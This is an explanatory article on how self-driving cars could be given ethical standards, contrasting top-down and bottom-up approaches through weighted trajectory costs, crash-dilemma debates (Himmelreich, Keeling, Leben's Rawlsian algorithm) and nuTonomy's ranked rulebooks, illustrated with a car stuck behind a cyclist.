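# Bottom-up approaches to ethical decision-making in self-driving cars

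## What bottom-up and top-down mean for a self-driving car

A self-driving car has software that steers, brakes and accelerates without a person at the controls. Much of what the software does affects people outside the car: how much room a cyclist gets, how early the car slows for a crosswalk behind a parked van, how long other drivers wait while it hesitates at a junction. Human drivers handle these things by habit and feel, but the designers of a self-driving car need standards for them and a way to arrive at those standards.

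A top-down approach starts from a general moral theory or principle, such as "minimise total harm", and derives the car's behaviour from it. Its advocates have often tested theories on crash dilemmas, imagined cases in which a collision is certain and the car can only choose who is harmed. A bottom-up approach builds the car's standards from real traffic situations, road practice or people's judgments about particular cases. It usually draws on ordinary driving situations, such as approaching a crosswalk or overtaking, in which interests conflict but no crash is certain.

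Both terms are older than the debate about self-driving cars, and researchers use each in more than one sense. To tell the senses apart, the reader first needs a rough picture of the car's software.

### From sensing to planning

Most designs split driving into sensing, prediction and planning. Sensing turns the raw output of cameras, radar and often lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of things around the car, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead or a painted line on the left. Prediction estimates what those things might do over the next few seconds and assigns a probability to each possibility. For example, the cyclist will probably ride straight on, but might swerve round a drain or turn off. The planner, which chooses the car's next movements, then generates many candidate trajectories, which are paths through space with a speed at each moment. It drops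 the ones the car can't physically follow, scores the others against the predicted futures, and passes the best to the steering and brakes, then repeats the process a moment later.

Some systems use a single neural network to go from camera image to trajectory, so programmers don't need to specify how trajectories are scored. The network still favours some trajectories over others.

Sensing and prediction also raise ethical questions (how sure must the software be that a shape is a child before the car brakes?), but scoring is the step that weighs one person's interests against another's. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) gave 18 experts a scenario that illustrates this. A passenger is riding to work for an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its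 present speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing in both directions, for safety reasons. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is currently empty.

The car can follow the cyclist, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the lines. Following is lawful and doesn't disturb the cyclist, but a stretch that should take the passenger five minutes takes ten. Squeezing past avoids the delay and keeps the car in its lane, but brings it close to the cyclist. Crossing the lines gives the cyclist plenty of room, but it breaks the law, and the car may not be able to see far ahead.

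A common way to compare such trajectories is a weighted sum of costs. For a trajectory $\tau$, let $R$ be the risk of injury, $D$ the delay and $L$ the amount of line crossing:

$$J(\tau) = w_R R(\tau) + w_D D(\tau) + w_L L(\tau)$$

The planner selects the trajectory with the lowest $J$. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented, but a real planner does this kind of arithmetic.

| Option | $R$ | $D$ | $L$ | $J$, all weights 1 | $J$, risk weight 3 | $J$, risk weight 3, line weight 0.3 |
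|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | **11** | 11 |
| Squeeze past | 7 | 1 | 0 | **8** | 22 | 22 |
| Cross the lines | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 17 | **10** |

The road situation is the same in the last three columns and only the weights differ, yet each option wins once. Choosing the weights is a value judgment. This is true even of setting them all to 1, which may look neutral but here makes the close pass win. Choosing what to score is a value judgment too. The cyclist's fright has no column in this table, and $R$ adds up danger to the cyclist, the passenger and anyone coming the other way, regardless of who bears it.

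A designer can also forbid line crossing instead of including it in the sum. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish hard constraints, which a system must never violate, from soft constraints, which it may stretch to pursue other goals. They match this to the distinction in ethics between absolute duties and *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. With a hard constraint on the yellow lines, the planner discards any trajectory that crosses them before it compares the rest, however long the car would be delayed.

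### Where the standards come from, and how the car holds them

Someone has to supply the weights and constraints, or the data that stand in for them. The usual reference for the two broad ways of doing this is *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), a paper from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Wendell Wallach set out the distinction again in *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*. In his account, a top-down approach uses a comprehensive ethical theory to define the control architecture of the whole system. His examples include utilitarianism, the golden rule and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Bottom-up approaches use learning, developmental or evolutionary techniques. The designers create an environment in which the system explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour.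 The moral goal, if there is one, is "an ideal to be discovered".

The top-down definition is mostly about where the standards come from, which is a theory, while the bottom-up definition is mostly about how the machine acquires them, which is by learning. An engineer who watches traffic for a month and then writes a rule by hand seems to fit neither definition.

Later definitions differ even more. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes top-down work as formalising principles from moral philosophy, such as Kant's categorical imperative. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) applies the term to any explicit safety rule or constraint that designers impose on a system. A speed limit programmed into a car is top-down under the second definition but has no clear place under the first, because it doesn't come from a moral theory.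 The meaning of "bottom-up" also varies. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) reserves it for machines that learn by observing human behaviour, without formal rules or moral philosophy. Stenseke's thesis on moral machines argues for developing them "bottom-up", meaning with careful attention to the human practices in which they will operate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* classes casuistry as bottom-up, though this centuries-old method of reasoning from particular cases doesn't require machine learning.

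A designer can decide separately whether a car's ethical standards come from moral theory or traffic practice, and whether the car applies them as written rules or learned behaviour. These two questions are understandably confused, because theory tends to be paired with written rules and practice with learned behaviour. The pairing arises because, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out, bottom-up approaches lend themselves to statistical and machine-learning methods, while logic-based methods suit top-down ones.

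The classic top-down machine follows an ethical theory written out as rules. In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung (2022) discuss the Utilibot, a proposed robot that aims to maximise human well-being. The utilitarian procedure they describe is to list the available options, calculate the expected utility of each, rank them and choose the highest. A car built this way and driving behind the cyclist would estimate the expected injury and lost time for everyone affected by each trajectory, then take the trajectory with the best total.

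A car could also learn its behaviour but take its ethical standards from a theory, though this combination is less familiar. Designers could train a network in simulation and reward it in proportion to total well-being, as measured by a utilitarian formula. The trained network would contain no identifiable utilitarian rule, but its standards would still come from utilitarianism. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which hybrid systems learn some of the information a theory needs, such as the utilities of outcomes, and then apply the theory top-down.

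Engineers can also turn traffic practice into written rules. Suppose an engineer studies how careful drivers pass bicycles on narrow roads and finds that they cross the line when they can see a long empty stretch and otherwise wait. She writes that condition into the car's planner. She used no theory of right action, and the car itself learned nothing. Wallach's account of bottom-up design still covers this case, since he remarks that the engineer can be the one who learns while building the system.

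The remaining pairing is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the recorded actions of human drivers. Given enough recordings of people stuck behind bicycles, the system will wait or cross in roughly the same circumstances as they did, even though no written rule in the software states what those circumstances are.

Even this grid is slightly too simple, because a machine can learn and still produce something people can read. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from examples, as bottom-up. But it produces a principle, so by form it belongs with the written rules.

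The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argued in 2018 that ordinary traffic deserves more attention than crash dilemmas, uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" to describe the form of a design. A top-down design implements principles that steer the car directly. In a bottom-up design the car learns its behaviour, for example with a neural network, and the reasons for a given choice are often hard to recover. He doubts that a top-down approach will succeed at crosswalks because nobody can easily say precisely what "slow down" means there when a car is close behind and the chance of pedestrians is unknown. This is a difficulty in writing out instructions, and it would arise even for an engineer who knew no moral theory.

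An engineer might write a rule such as "approach a crosswalk with a blocked view at no more than 15 km/h" by copying the habits of careful drivers. The rule is top-down in Himmelreich's usage because it is explicit, and bottom-up only by source. The network that trains on a utilitarian reward is bottom-up in Himmelreich's usage and top-down by source. The definitions at the start of this section use source because it is the better basis for the terms when the subject is where a car's standards should come from.

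The separation also shows which objections apply to which designs. Song and Yeung make two main objections to top-down approaches. The first, that people persistently disagree about moral theories, applies to any design that takes its ethics from theory, even if a network learned the theory by training. The second, that morality may not be codifiable, applies to any written rules, including those an engineer derived from watching traffic. Against bottom-up approaches, they object that learned systems are opaque, that ordinary people's data contain ordinary people's prejudices, and that a future case may depend on a feature missing from the training set. Opacity is a problem for learned behaviour but not for the engineer's rule about bicycles. Prejudice comes from the source, so it can affect that rule too if the drivers she watched were inconsiderate. Missing features can be a problem for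 every design.

*Specifying Agent Ethics* also reports that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, because engineers can draw on a long history of program verification for symbolic reasoning. Checks on purely learned systems give probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions. The paper adds that the existing techniques also work on hybrid systems that have learned an explicit set of rules. So the advantage comes from having rules that a verifier can inspect, and it makes little difference where those rules came from.

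### Context-sensitive rules

Much of what bottom-up designers produce consists of context-sensitive rules, which are driving rules whose requirements, or whose priority over other rules, depend on stated features of the situation. For the cyclist, a rule with a variable requirement might be: *do not cross a solid double line, unless the vehicle ahead is moving at half your speed or less and you can see that the opposite lane is empty for the whole distance the pass requires.* With variable priority, the ban on crossing would stay as it is but, in those same conditions, would rank below keeping a wide gap to the cyclist and keeping traffic moving.

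The "stated features" must be ones the car can measure, such as the distance in the example. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25, and the car must gain 30 metres on the bicycle to get from safely behind to safely in front. The difference in speed is about 6.9 metres per second, so the pass takes about 4.3 seconds. In that time the car covers 60 metres, and so would an oncoming car at the same speed. The rule requires at least 120 metres of visibly empty road, plus a margin, and the planner can compare that distance with what the sensors measure. If a bend cuts the view to 80 metres, the car is no longer permitted to pass and stays behind the bicycle.

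A fixed rule, like "never cross a solid double line", has no such conditions. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since even this rule depends on the line being solid. The rule is fixed because, once it applies, nothing else about the scene changes what the car must do.

A moral principle is more general and names no road features. Allen, Wallach and Smit contrast "Obey posted speed limits" with "Never cause harm to a human being", and only the speed-limit rule specifies what a planner should compute. Somebody still has to work out what the harm principle requires of a car behind a bicycle. If it also forbids imposing any risk of harm, it rules out squeezing past and crossing into the oncoming lane, and arguably following as well, since a driver behind may lose patience and attempt something more dangerous. Allen, Wallach and Smit complain more generally that philosophers' principles often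 recommend incompatible actions or fail to recommend any.

A case-by-case verdict is at the other extreme. Ask an experienced driver what the car should do in the scene above and she may answer "cross". Her answer settles that case, but it doesn't show which facts led her to it or whether she would say the same in rain. Moral particularists think that moral judgment has to work in this way. On their view, as described in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), whether a feature matters in a new situation, and what role it plays there, depends on the other features present, so general rules are at best rules of thumb. A context-sensitive rule conflicts with strict particularism because it assumes that designers can name the relevant features in advance, or nearly all of them. An engineer might accept this assumption because, according to the survey, a particularist machine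 would need training on all possible cases, which is impossible, or would have to extrapolate without generalising, which is very hard.

Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that if a machine must follow its rules strictly, every exception must be added to the rule, which can become extremely long. The line-crossing rule already has two conditions and does not yet cover side roads, hidden driveways, or a cyclist who is signalling left.

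Context-sensitivity describes a rule's structure, so a context-sensitive rule can come from either a top-down or a bottom-up approach. A utilitarian could derive the 120-metre rule by calculating expected harm, and an engineer could find nearly the same rule by watching drivers.

### Realism, predictability and coverage

Realism is one measure for comparing designs with different sources and forms. It is how closely the situations that supply a design's standards resemble those the car will meet. The cyclist scene is realistic in this sense, while a crash dilemma is much less so. Realistic situations can still supply bad standards, as when the recordings show drivers passing too close to cyclists.

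Predictability is how well road users, engineers and regulators can tell in advance what the car will do. These groups may disagree about how predictable a given car is. A regulator can read and test a written rule, while a cyclist who has never seen the code goes by how cars usually behave. A car that imitates local drivers might be more predictable to her, even though no engineer can state its rule.

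Coverage is the share of situations, including rare ones, for which an approach gives a usable answer. A principle like "maximise well-being" has an answer for everything in theory, but a car may not be able to work it out in time. Allen, Wallach and Smit note that some ethical principles appear computationally intractable, because the consequences of any action continue without limit. A car's planner has a fraction of a second. Specific rules fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Allen, Wallach and Smit describe a system of constraints as a "bounded morality", which behaves inoffensively within the situations its designers anticipated.

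Records of ordinary traffic are realistic because they contain what usually happens, and they therefore include few rare events. A design based on them alone may cover those events poorly. Imagined cases can fill the gap, with some loss of realism. There is a similar trade-off between handling detail and being easy to follow. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which concerns organ allocation, credits top-down organisation with justifications that people can understand, and bottom-up learning with the potential to deal with complex facts in particular cases.

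These conflicts are common but not inevitable. If most drivers already pass cyclists in a certain way, a rule based on that behaviour could make a car both more realistic and easier to anticipate. The yellow lines show how quickly conflicts appear. "Never cross" is as predictable as a rule can be, but it leaves a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry that blocks the lane. An exception for stationary obstacles lets the rule handle this case, and another for slow cyclists brings it closer to how people drive. Each exception also makes it harder for an oncoming driver who sees the car drift toward the line to know whether it is about to cross.

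## The case against starting from crash dilemmas, and the replies

The car behind the cyclist always had an option that would probably hurt nobody. Much of the writing on the ethics of self-driving cars starts from crash dilemmas, in which the car has no such option. Basl and Behrends note in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated public and academic discussion. Crash dilemmas come from the trolley cases of moral philosophy, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person.

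### One crash, three answers

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a typical example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car, too close for a self-driving car to stop. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits them, and each has a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance of surviving. Anyone outside the collision has a 0.99 chance of surviving. The third row below is an invented addition, in which the car scrapes along parked vehicles. This hurts the passenger but slows the car somewhat before it reaches the pedestrians.

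| Option | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 | 0.05 |
| Swerve into the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | **1.03** | 0.01 |
| Scrape the parked vehicles | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.80 | **0.40** |

A utilitarian car minimises total harm, so it swerves into the wall.

A car with a strict duty not to redirect harm brakes in a straight line. Swerving would endanger a passenger who was otherwise safe, and on this view no number of pedestrians makes that permissible. Other duty-based theories are less strict. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) recounts the view of Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley case. She thought a trolley's driver may steer away from five people towards one, because he kills someone either way and the duty not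 to kill five is stronger. A car already heading for four pedestrians looks a lot like that driver's trolley, so Foot's view would seem to permit swerving into the wall.

The third answer comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. He asked which rules people would accept if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy, and he thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) applies this "maximin" rule to chances of survival. For each action, the car finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone would have, then takes the action that makes this lowest chance highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next lowest chances, and if every comparison is tied, it picks at random. In the table, the Rawlsian car scrapes the parked vehicles.

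Without that third option it would brake, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, and four people would probably die to spare one. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that this looks less strange to someone who doesn't know which of the five people she will be. But if she had an equal chance of being any of them, her probability of survival would be 0.79 if the car swerved and 0.24 if it braked. She would choose braking only if, like Rawls, she refused to assume equal chances. The rule also favours whoever is most fragile, so a passenger might gain protection by leaving her seat belt off. According to the blog, this incentive is weak because crash dilemmas are rare and seat belts help in every other crash.

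Other researchers asked the public through the Moral Machine, a website run from MIT that showed visitors pairs of crash outcomes and asked which the car should choose. In one scenario, the brakes have failed and the car can either kill two men, a girl and a boy who are crossing on red, or swerve and kill three elderly people and a man who are crossing on green. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* (Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez) reports that the site had gathered 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories by 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

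The Moral Machine drew on judgments about cases, so its source material was closer to that of a bottom-up method than Leben's algorithm's is, though the cases were unrealistic. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues add that an action isn't right just because a majority believes it is.

### Unavoidable, yet under control

Himmelreich doubts that cars will face crash dilemmas at all. He argues that when a car can't avoid a collision, it can rarely still control who gets hurt.

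If the car's systems fail, a crash may be unavoidable, but failures tend to occur together, so a car that can't brake may not be able to control where it goes either. If the car is working perfectly and a pedestrian steps out, it has time to choose at low speed, but the choice is between a pedestrian who might die and a passenger who would probably only be injured if the car hit a wall. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably doesn't have enough time or grip to carry out a choice.

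Himmelreich presents this as a worry, since it depends on engineering facts that he doesn't claim to know. It is also a stronger objection to philosophers' simplified dilemmas, with a life at stake on each side, than to crash choices in general. If a car can hit either a pedestrian or a wall at 30 km/h, its designers still have to decide what it does, which affects who gets hurt. Keeling mentions another possible example, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

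David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, made a bolder claim in August 2026 when he called the dilemma a myth. According to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, he thinks a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident. The article follows this with the question "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

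Twohig describes a design aim that real cars fall short of. Defant (2026) reports in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* that a Waymo struck a child in January 2026. The climate campaigner Luiza Hatlestad (2026) writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones, and that three cars did so again after a fix. These incidents show cars getting into situations that good design should have prevented. They were not crash dilemmas, since nothing in either account suggests that a car had to choose between victims.

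Waymo's record is too short to show that crash dilemmas never happen. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a dilemma came up once every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. Waymo's fleet has covered at least 200 million miles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, and 200 million is only a sixtieth of 12 billion.

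Even a car that never faced a crash dilemma would raise an ethical question. To be certain of never hitting someone who steps out from behind a van, it would have to crawl past every van. If it goes any faster, its designers have accepted some risk to pedestrians in exchange for time. Designing the car to avoid dilemmas therefore moves the value judgment earlier, to the choice of speed.

According to what Keeling calls the Not Going to Happen Argument, crash dilemmas are irrelevant to how designers should program cars because cars will never face one. Keeling grants for the sake of argument that cars never will, but replies that the conclusion also depends on the assumption that imagined cases matter only if cars will face cases of that type, which he thinks is false. He compares imagined cases to the ideal gas law, which describes many real gases well even though no real gas consists of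 particles without size. Likewise, a simplified case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

Keeling uses the method against *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, in which Julian de Freitas and colleagues argue that the dilemmas are too contrived for practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. An early version of the paper called avoiding harm "the main safety goal for any driver". Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle hits the pedestrians and kills them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it kills him but deflects the motorcycle away from the crowd. A car designed only to minimise total harm would have to ram him, but Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If so, something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

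This is a good argument against treating total harm as the only standard, but de Freitas and colleagues called it the "main" one. The comparison with gases is weaker, because physicists can measure real gases to learn where the ideal gas law works, and nobody can check a moral principle against a real junction in the same way. People's intuitions about crash dilemmas are also doubtful evidence. Himmelreich points out that people judge best in familiar surroundings, and crash dilemmas are nothing like those. In Joshua Greene's experiments, most people objected to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley but accepted dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify the difference. Keeling doesn't answer this worry. He shows that crash dilemmas can be relevant even if they never happen, but he gives designers no reason to start with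 them.

### From certain deaths to small risks

In a crash dilemma, the result of each option is known, but a real car has only probabilities, even for whether a collision will happen. Himmelreich objects that a principle that gives a clear verdict under certainty may not give a sensible one under risk.

The strict duty not to redirect harm is an example. A car moves 20 centimetres towards the centre of the road to give a cyclist more room, which slightly raises the risk to oncoming drivers. If the duty covers any added risk, it forbids this move and most other steering. If it covers only risks above some level, a designer has to set that level, and she can't work it out from a case in which death is certain.

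Himmelreich also doubts that verdicts carry over from one dilemma to the next. Changing a person's age, or who broke the traffic rules, may change what seems right.

Keeling discusses both points as the Moral Difference Argument. He accepts that real crashes have features that dilemmas leave out, such as who caused the crash or what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Dilemmas therefore can't supply the whole answer. But if the difference between killing and letting die matters, it still matters when responsibility does too.

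His answer about risk uses the standard model of decisions under uncertainty. Let $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_n$ be the ways the world might be, such as "the pedestrian steps out" and "the pedestrian stays put". Let $cr(\omega_i)$ be the car's degree of belief in each, and $u(x_i)$ the moral value of what happens if the car takes a given action in that world. On the best-known rule, the car picks the action with the highest value of

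$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Risk enters through $cr$. Keeling says that crash dilemmas bear only on $u$: they help to show which features make an outcome better or worse, and a designer needs to know that whether or not the outcome is certain.

Suppose that killing a pedestrian has a value of −100,000 and a few seconds' delay has a value of −1. If the car keeps its speed, it will kill a pedestrian who steps out, but if it slows, it can stop in time. When the chance of someone stepping out is 1 in 50,000, keeping speed scores −2 and slowing scores −1, so the car slows. When the chance is 1 in 200,000, keeping speed scores −0.5, so the car keeps its speed. At every crosswalk, the car's choice depends on how much worse a death is than a delay. A crash dilemma compares deaths with deaths, so it might help to decide whether killing a pedestrian is worse than letting one die, but it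 doesn't show how to weigh a death against a delay.

The formula also isn't neutral between moral theories. Leben's car chooses by the survival chances of whoever is least likely to survive, not by adding up values weighted by probability. An absolute duty not to kill can't be given a finite value in $u$, and an infinite value would rule out any action that carried a chance of killing. Keeling accepts that reasoning across possible worlds is an additional problem. His reply shows that dilemmas can contribute to $u$, but there is still a limit to how much a designer can learn from them.

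### Whose answer counts

Himmelreich next objects that crash dilemmas present a political problem as a moral one. Solving a dilemma means choosing an action and justifying it, usually with a moral theory. But people disagree deeply about moral theories, and a standard for self-driving cars applies to everyone, including those who reject the theory behind it. People therefore need a compromise they can live with, and working out what one agent should do won't produce one.

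In reply to what he calls the Wrong Question Argument, Keeling agrees that a standard needs broad acceptance but denies that this excludes moral reasoning. Most people accept laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. He also denies that acceptance is enough. If a society agreed that cars should brake later for members of an unpopular minority, there would still be a moral reason to reject the standard.

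The point about minorities is hard to answer. The comparison with murder is less convincing, because nearly every moral theory condemns murder, but the theories disagree about the case of the wall and the four pedestrians.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues defend a revised political reading. They separate the moral question "What shall I do?", which concerns how one person treats other people's interests, from the political question "What shall we do?", which concerns a community's ends and the means it has. A driver whose brakes fail faces the moral question, while a legislator writing rules for all cars faces the political one. They think rules for emergencies are as political as rules for crosswalks. They accept Keeling's point that a good standard need not be a sum of individual preferences. A parliament could require cars to put pedestrians first because they are the weaker party and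 because anyone may walk one day and ride the next. Lawmakers could usefully learn what people believe from surveys like the Moral Machine, but they wouldn't have to adopt the majority's verdicts.

On this account, a community that ranks individual freedom above safety could get more dangerous cars. Others may call that ranking immoral, but Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues don't think it is the legislators' job to hold that debate. Keeling's worry about immoral collective choices therefore remains. Himmelreich's worry about disagreement also remains, and it is the only one of his objections that would apply to a top-down approach even if its advocates never mentioned a crash dilemma.

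### Rules for the car, or reasons for its designers

Himmelreich also argues that crash dilemmas don't match how engineers often build self-driving cars. The dilemmas suit a "top-down" design, by which he means one with explicit principles, but engineers often use neural networks. Philosophers may therefore produce answers in a form that engineers can't use. The dilemmas also don't help engineers choose between written rules and learned behaviour, though that choice could greatly affect safety.

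Keeling calls this the Impossible Deliberation Argument and accepts much of it. He considers it decisive against collision optimisation algorithms such as Leben's, which take a crash dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. Such an algorithm needs explicit rules, as well as knowledge the car is unlikely to have. A car may not be sure how many people are in front of it, let alone how likely each is to survive. If the pedestrians' 0.05 chance of survival and the passenger's 0.01 were swapped, the Rawlsian car would swerve into the wall instead of braking, so a difference of four percentage points decides who is likely to die. Philosophical Disquisitions takes a more hopeful view of whether cars could estimate such figures from accident records.

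Keeling may concede too much about explicit rules, since a planner that scores trajectories with a weighted sum can already include a written crash rule. Missing knowledge is the more serious problem because it affects learned systems too.

Keeling replies that designers could use crash dilemmas to work out what matters, without giving the car anything to calculate. Engineers, philosophers and others affected would then use those conclusions when they discuss the ethical side of technical decisions. Keeling's proposal parallels the utilitarian distinction between a decision procedure, which is a way of deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right. A utilitarian can believe that only well-being matters and still think people do more good by acting from gratitude or kindness than by calculating.

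His example is Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it forbids killing one person merely as a means of saving more, but it can permit a death that results from the event that saves the others. The principle would probably forbid ramming the motorcyclist, since hitting him is what deflects the skid. It could permit turning into the wall, since the turn saves the pedestrians and the passenger's death does nothing to protect them.

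This argument successfully defends the use of crash dilemmas in discussions among designers. The objection to installing their answers directly in cars still holds, and Keeling agrees. Someone also has to turn Kamm's distinction into a number or a training signal that affects how the car moves, and further crash dilemmas won't help much with that.

### What "slow down" means

Himmelreich proposes studying ordinary driving situations instead, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic or a crosswalk with a blocked view. He gives two reasons, which he calls specificity and scale, why it isn't enough to give the obvious answer that a car should slow down when it can't see whether anyone is about to cross. Krügel and Uhl (2022) likewise deny that "hitting the brakes" settles how cars should distribute risk in regular traffic.

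Specificity is the problem of turning an instruction into an exact setting. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h slows down as it nears a crosswalk, and a pedestrian then steps out 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it had slowed to 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres. At 40 km/h it needs more than 14 metres, and it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Both speeds satisfy an instruction to slow down, so the designer has to choose between them. The designer also has to decide how the speed should vary with the traffic behind, the time of day and the kind of street, or train a system that will decide.

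Small differences in driving matter more in self-driving cars because one setting governs every car that runs the software, whereas the way one reasonable person takes a crosswalk hardly affects the total number of injuries. In an invented fleet of 100,000 cars, each car passes 20 blind crosswalks a day. A faster setting injures someone once in 10 million approaches, while a slower one halves that risk and adds two seconds to each approach. At the faster setting, a single car would injure someone about once in 1,370 years, so its owner would never notice the difference. Across the fleet, the slower setting prevents about 36 injuries a year and adds about 1,100 hours a day to passengers' travel time.

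Besides safety and time, a car's driving style affects emissions and noise, which rise with harder braking and acceleration. The law can also give designers bad incentives. In the United States, damages for an injury depend partly on lost income, so a company that wanted equal liability everywhere would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. In a version of his argument for general readers, Himmelreich says that such questions concern everyone in a city, so the city must agree on answers, and he calls extreme situations "a distraction".

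The argument from specificity and scale is convincing about which situations deserve attention, but less decisive about where the standards should come from. Himmelreich warns against simply copying human drivers, whose willingness to yield varies with a pedestrian's age, race and income. A utilitarian could also accept all his points about crosswalks and calculate the best speed from expected injuries and lost time. She would still need a figure for how many hours of delay equal one injury, and other people would dispute it. Traffic law already settles some of these trade-offs through speed limits and rules about who gives way.

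## Traffic rules ranked by priority

Traffic law requires a driver to keep to her side of a solid double line and to leave a cyclist enough room, but it rarely specifies which duty comes first when she can't pass the cyclist without breaking one of them. Writing an exception for every such conflict soon makes the rules too long to manage. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead, so that the car breaks a rule only to obey a higher-ranked one. They developed this method, called a rulebook, at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and used it on the company's cars.

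### How a rulebook compares trajectories

A rule in this sense is a function $r$ that gives each trajectory a number. Zero means that the trajectory complies, and a larger number means a worse violation. (Strictly, the function scores the movements of everyone on the scene, so a rule can cover what the car causes other people to do.)

How the function measures a violation affects how the car drives. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. If every trajectory that exceeds it scores 1, a car that has to speed up briefly can't lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess. A car that spends 10 seconds above the limit and peaks at 50 km/h scores 10 by duration and 50 by the product. A car that spends 4 seconds above it and peaks at 60 km/h scores 4 and 60, so the first car did worse by duration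 and the second by the product. For collisions with people, they give the example of scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone can still lower its score by braking.

A rulebook combines a set of rules with an order of priority. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher one:

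$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

When the rules are ranked in a single list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. This is a lexicographic order, the same method used to alphabetize words. Unlike a hard constraint, it doesn't rule out any trajectory, so the car takes the least bad option even when every option is terrible.

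Like other written rules, a rulebook can take its standards from any source. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks are mostly bottom-up because they consist largely of traffic law, common sense and local driving custom, although they can also include rules from ethics.

### The cyclist under different rankings

Three rules are enough to show what a ranking does in the case of the car behind the cyclist. The clearance rule measures how many metres the car falls short of a 1.5-metre gap, the line rule measures seconds spent over the double line, and the progress rule measures minutes of delay. The delay and the length of the pass match the earlier example, and the other scores are again invented.

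| Option | Clearance (m short) | Line (s over) | Progress (min late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Squeeze past | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |

If clearance ranks first, the planner rules out squeezing past. The car then follows if the line ranks above progress, but crosses the line if that order is reversed, because following would delay it. If the line ranks first, progress second and clearance last, the car squeezes past, since only that option avoids both crossing the line and delay.

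Each option here breaks exactly one rule, so the car always breaks the lowest-ranked rule, and the order of the top two makes no difference. In ranking the rules, the designer makes an ethical choice about who loses out when they conflict: the passenger, the cyclist, or whoever relies on cars to stay behind the line.

A ranking is easier to write down and explain than a weighted sum because the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay a metre of clearance is worth. But the car also ignores how badly it breaks a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher one. If progress ranks last and passing a bicycle would break a higher-ranked rule, the car stays behind the bicycle whether the delay is five minutes or fifty.

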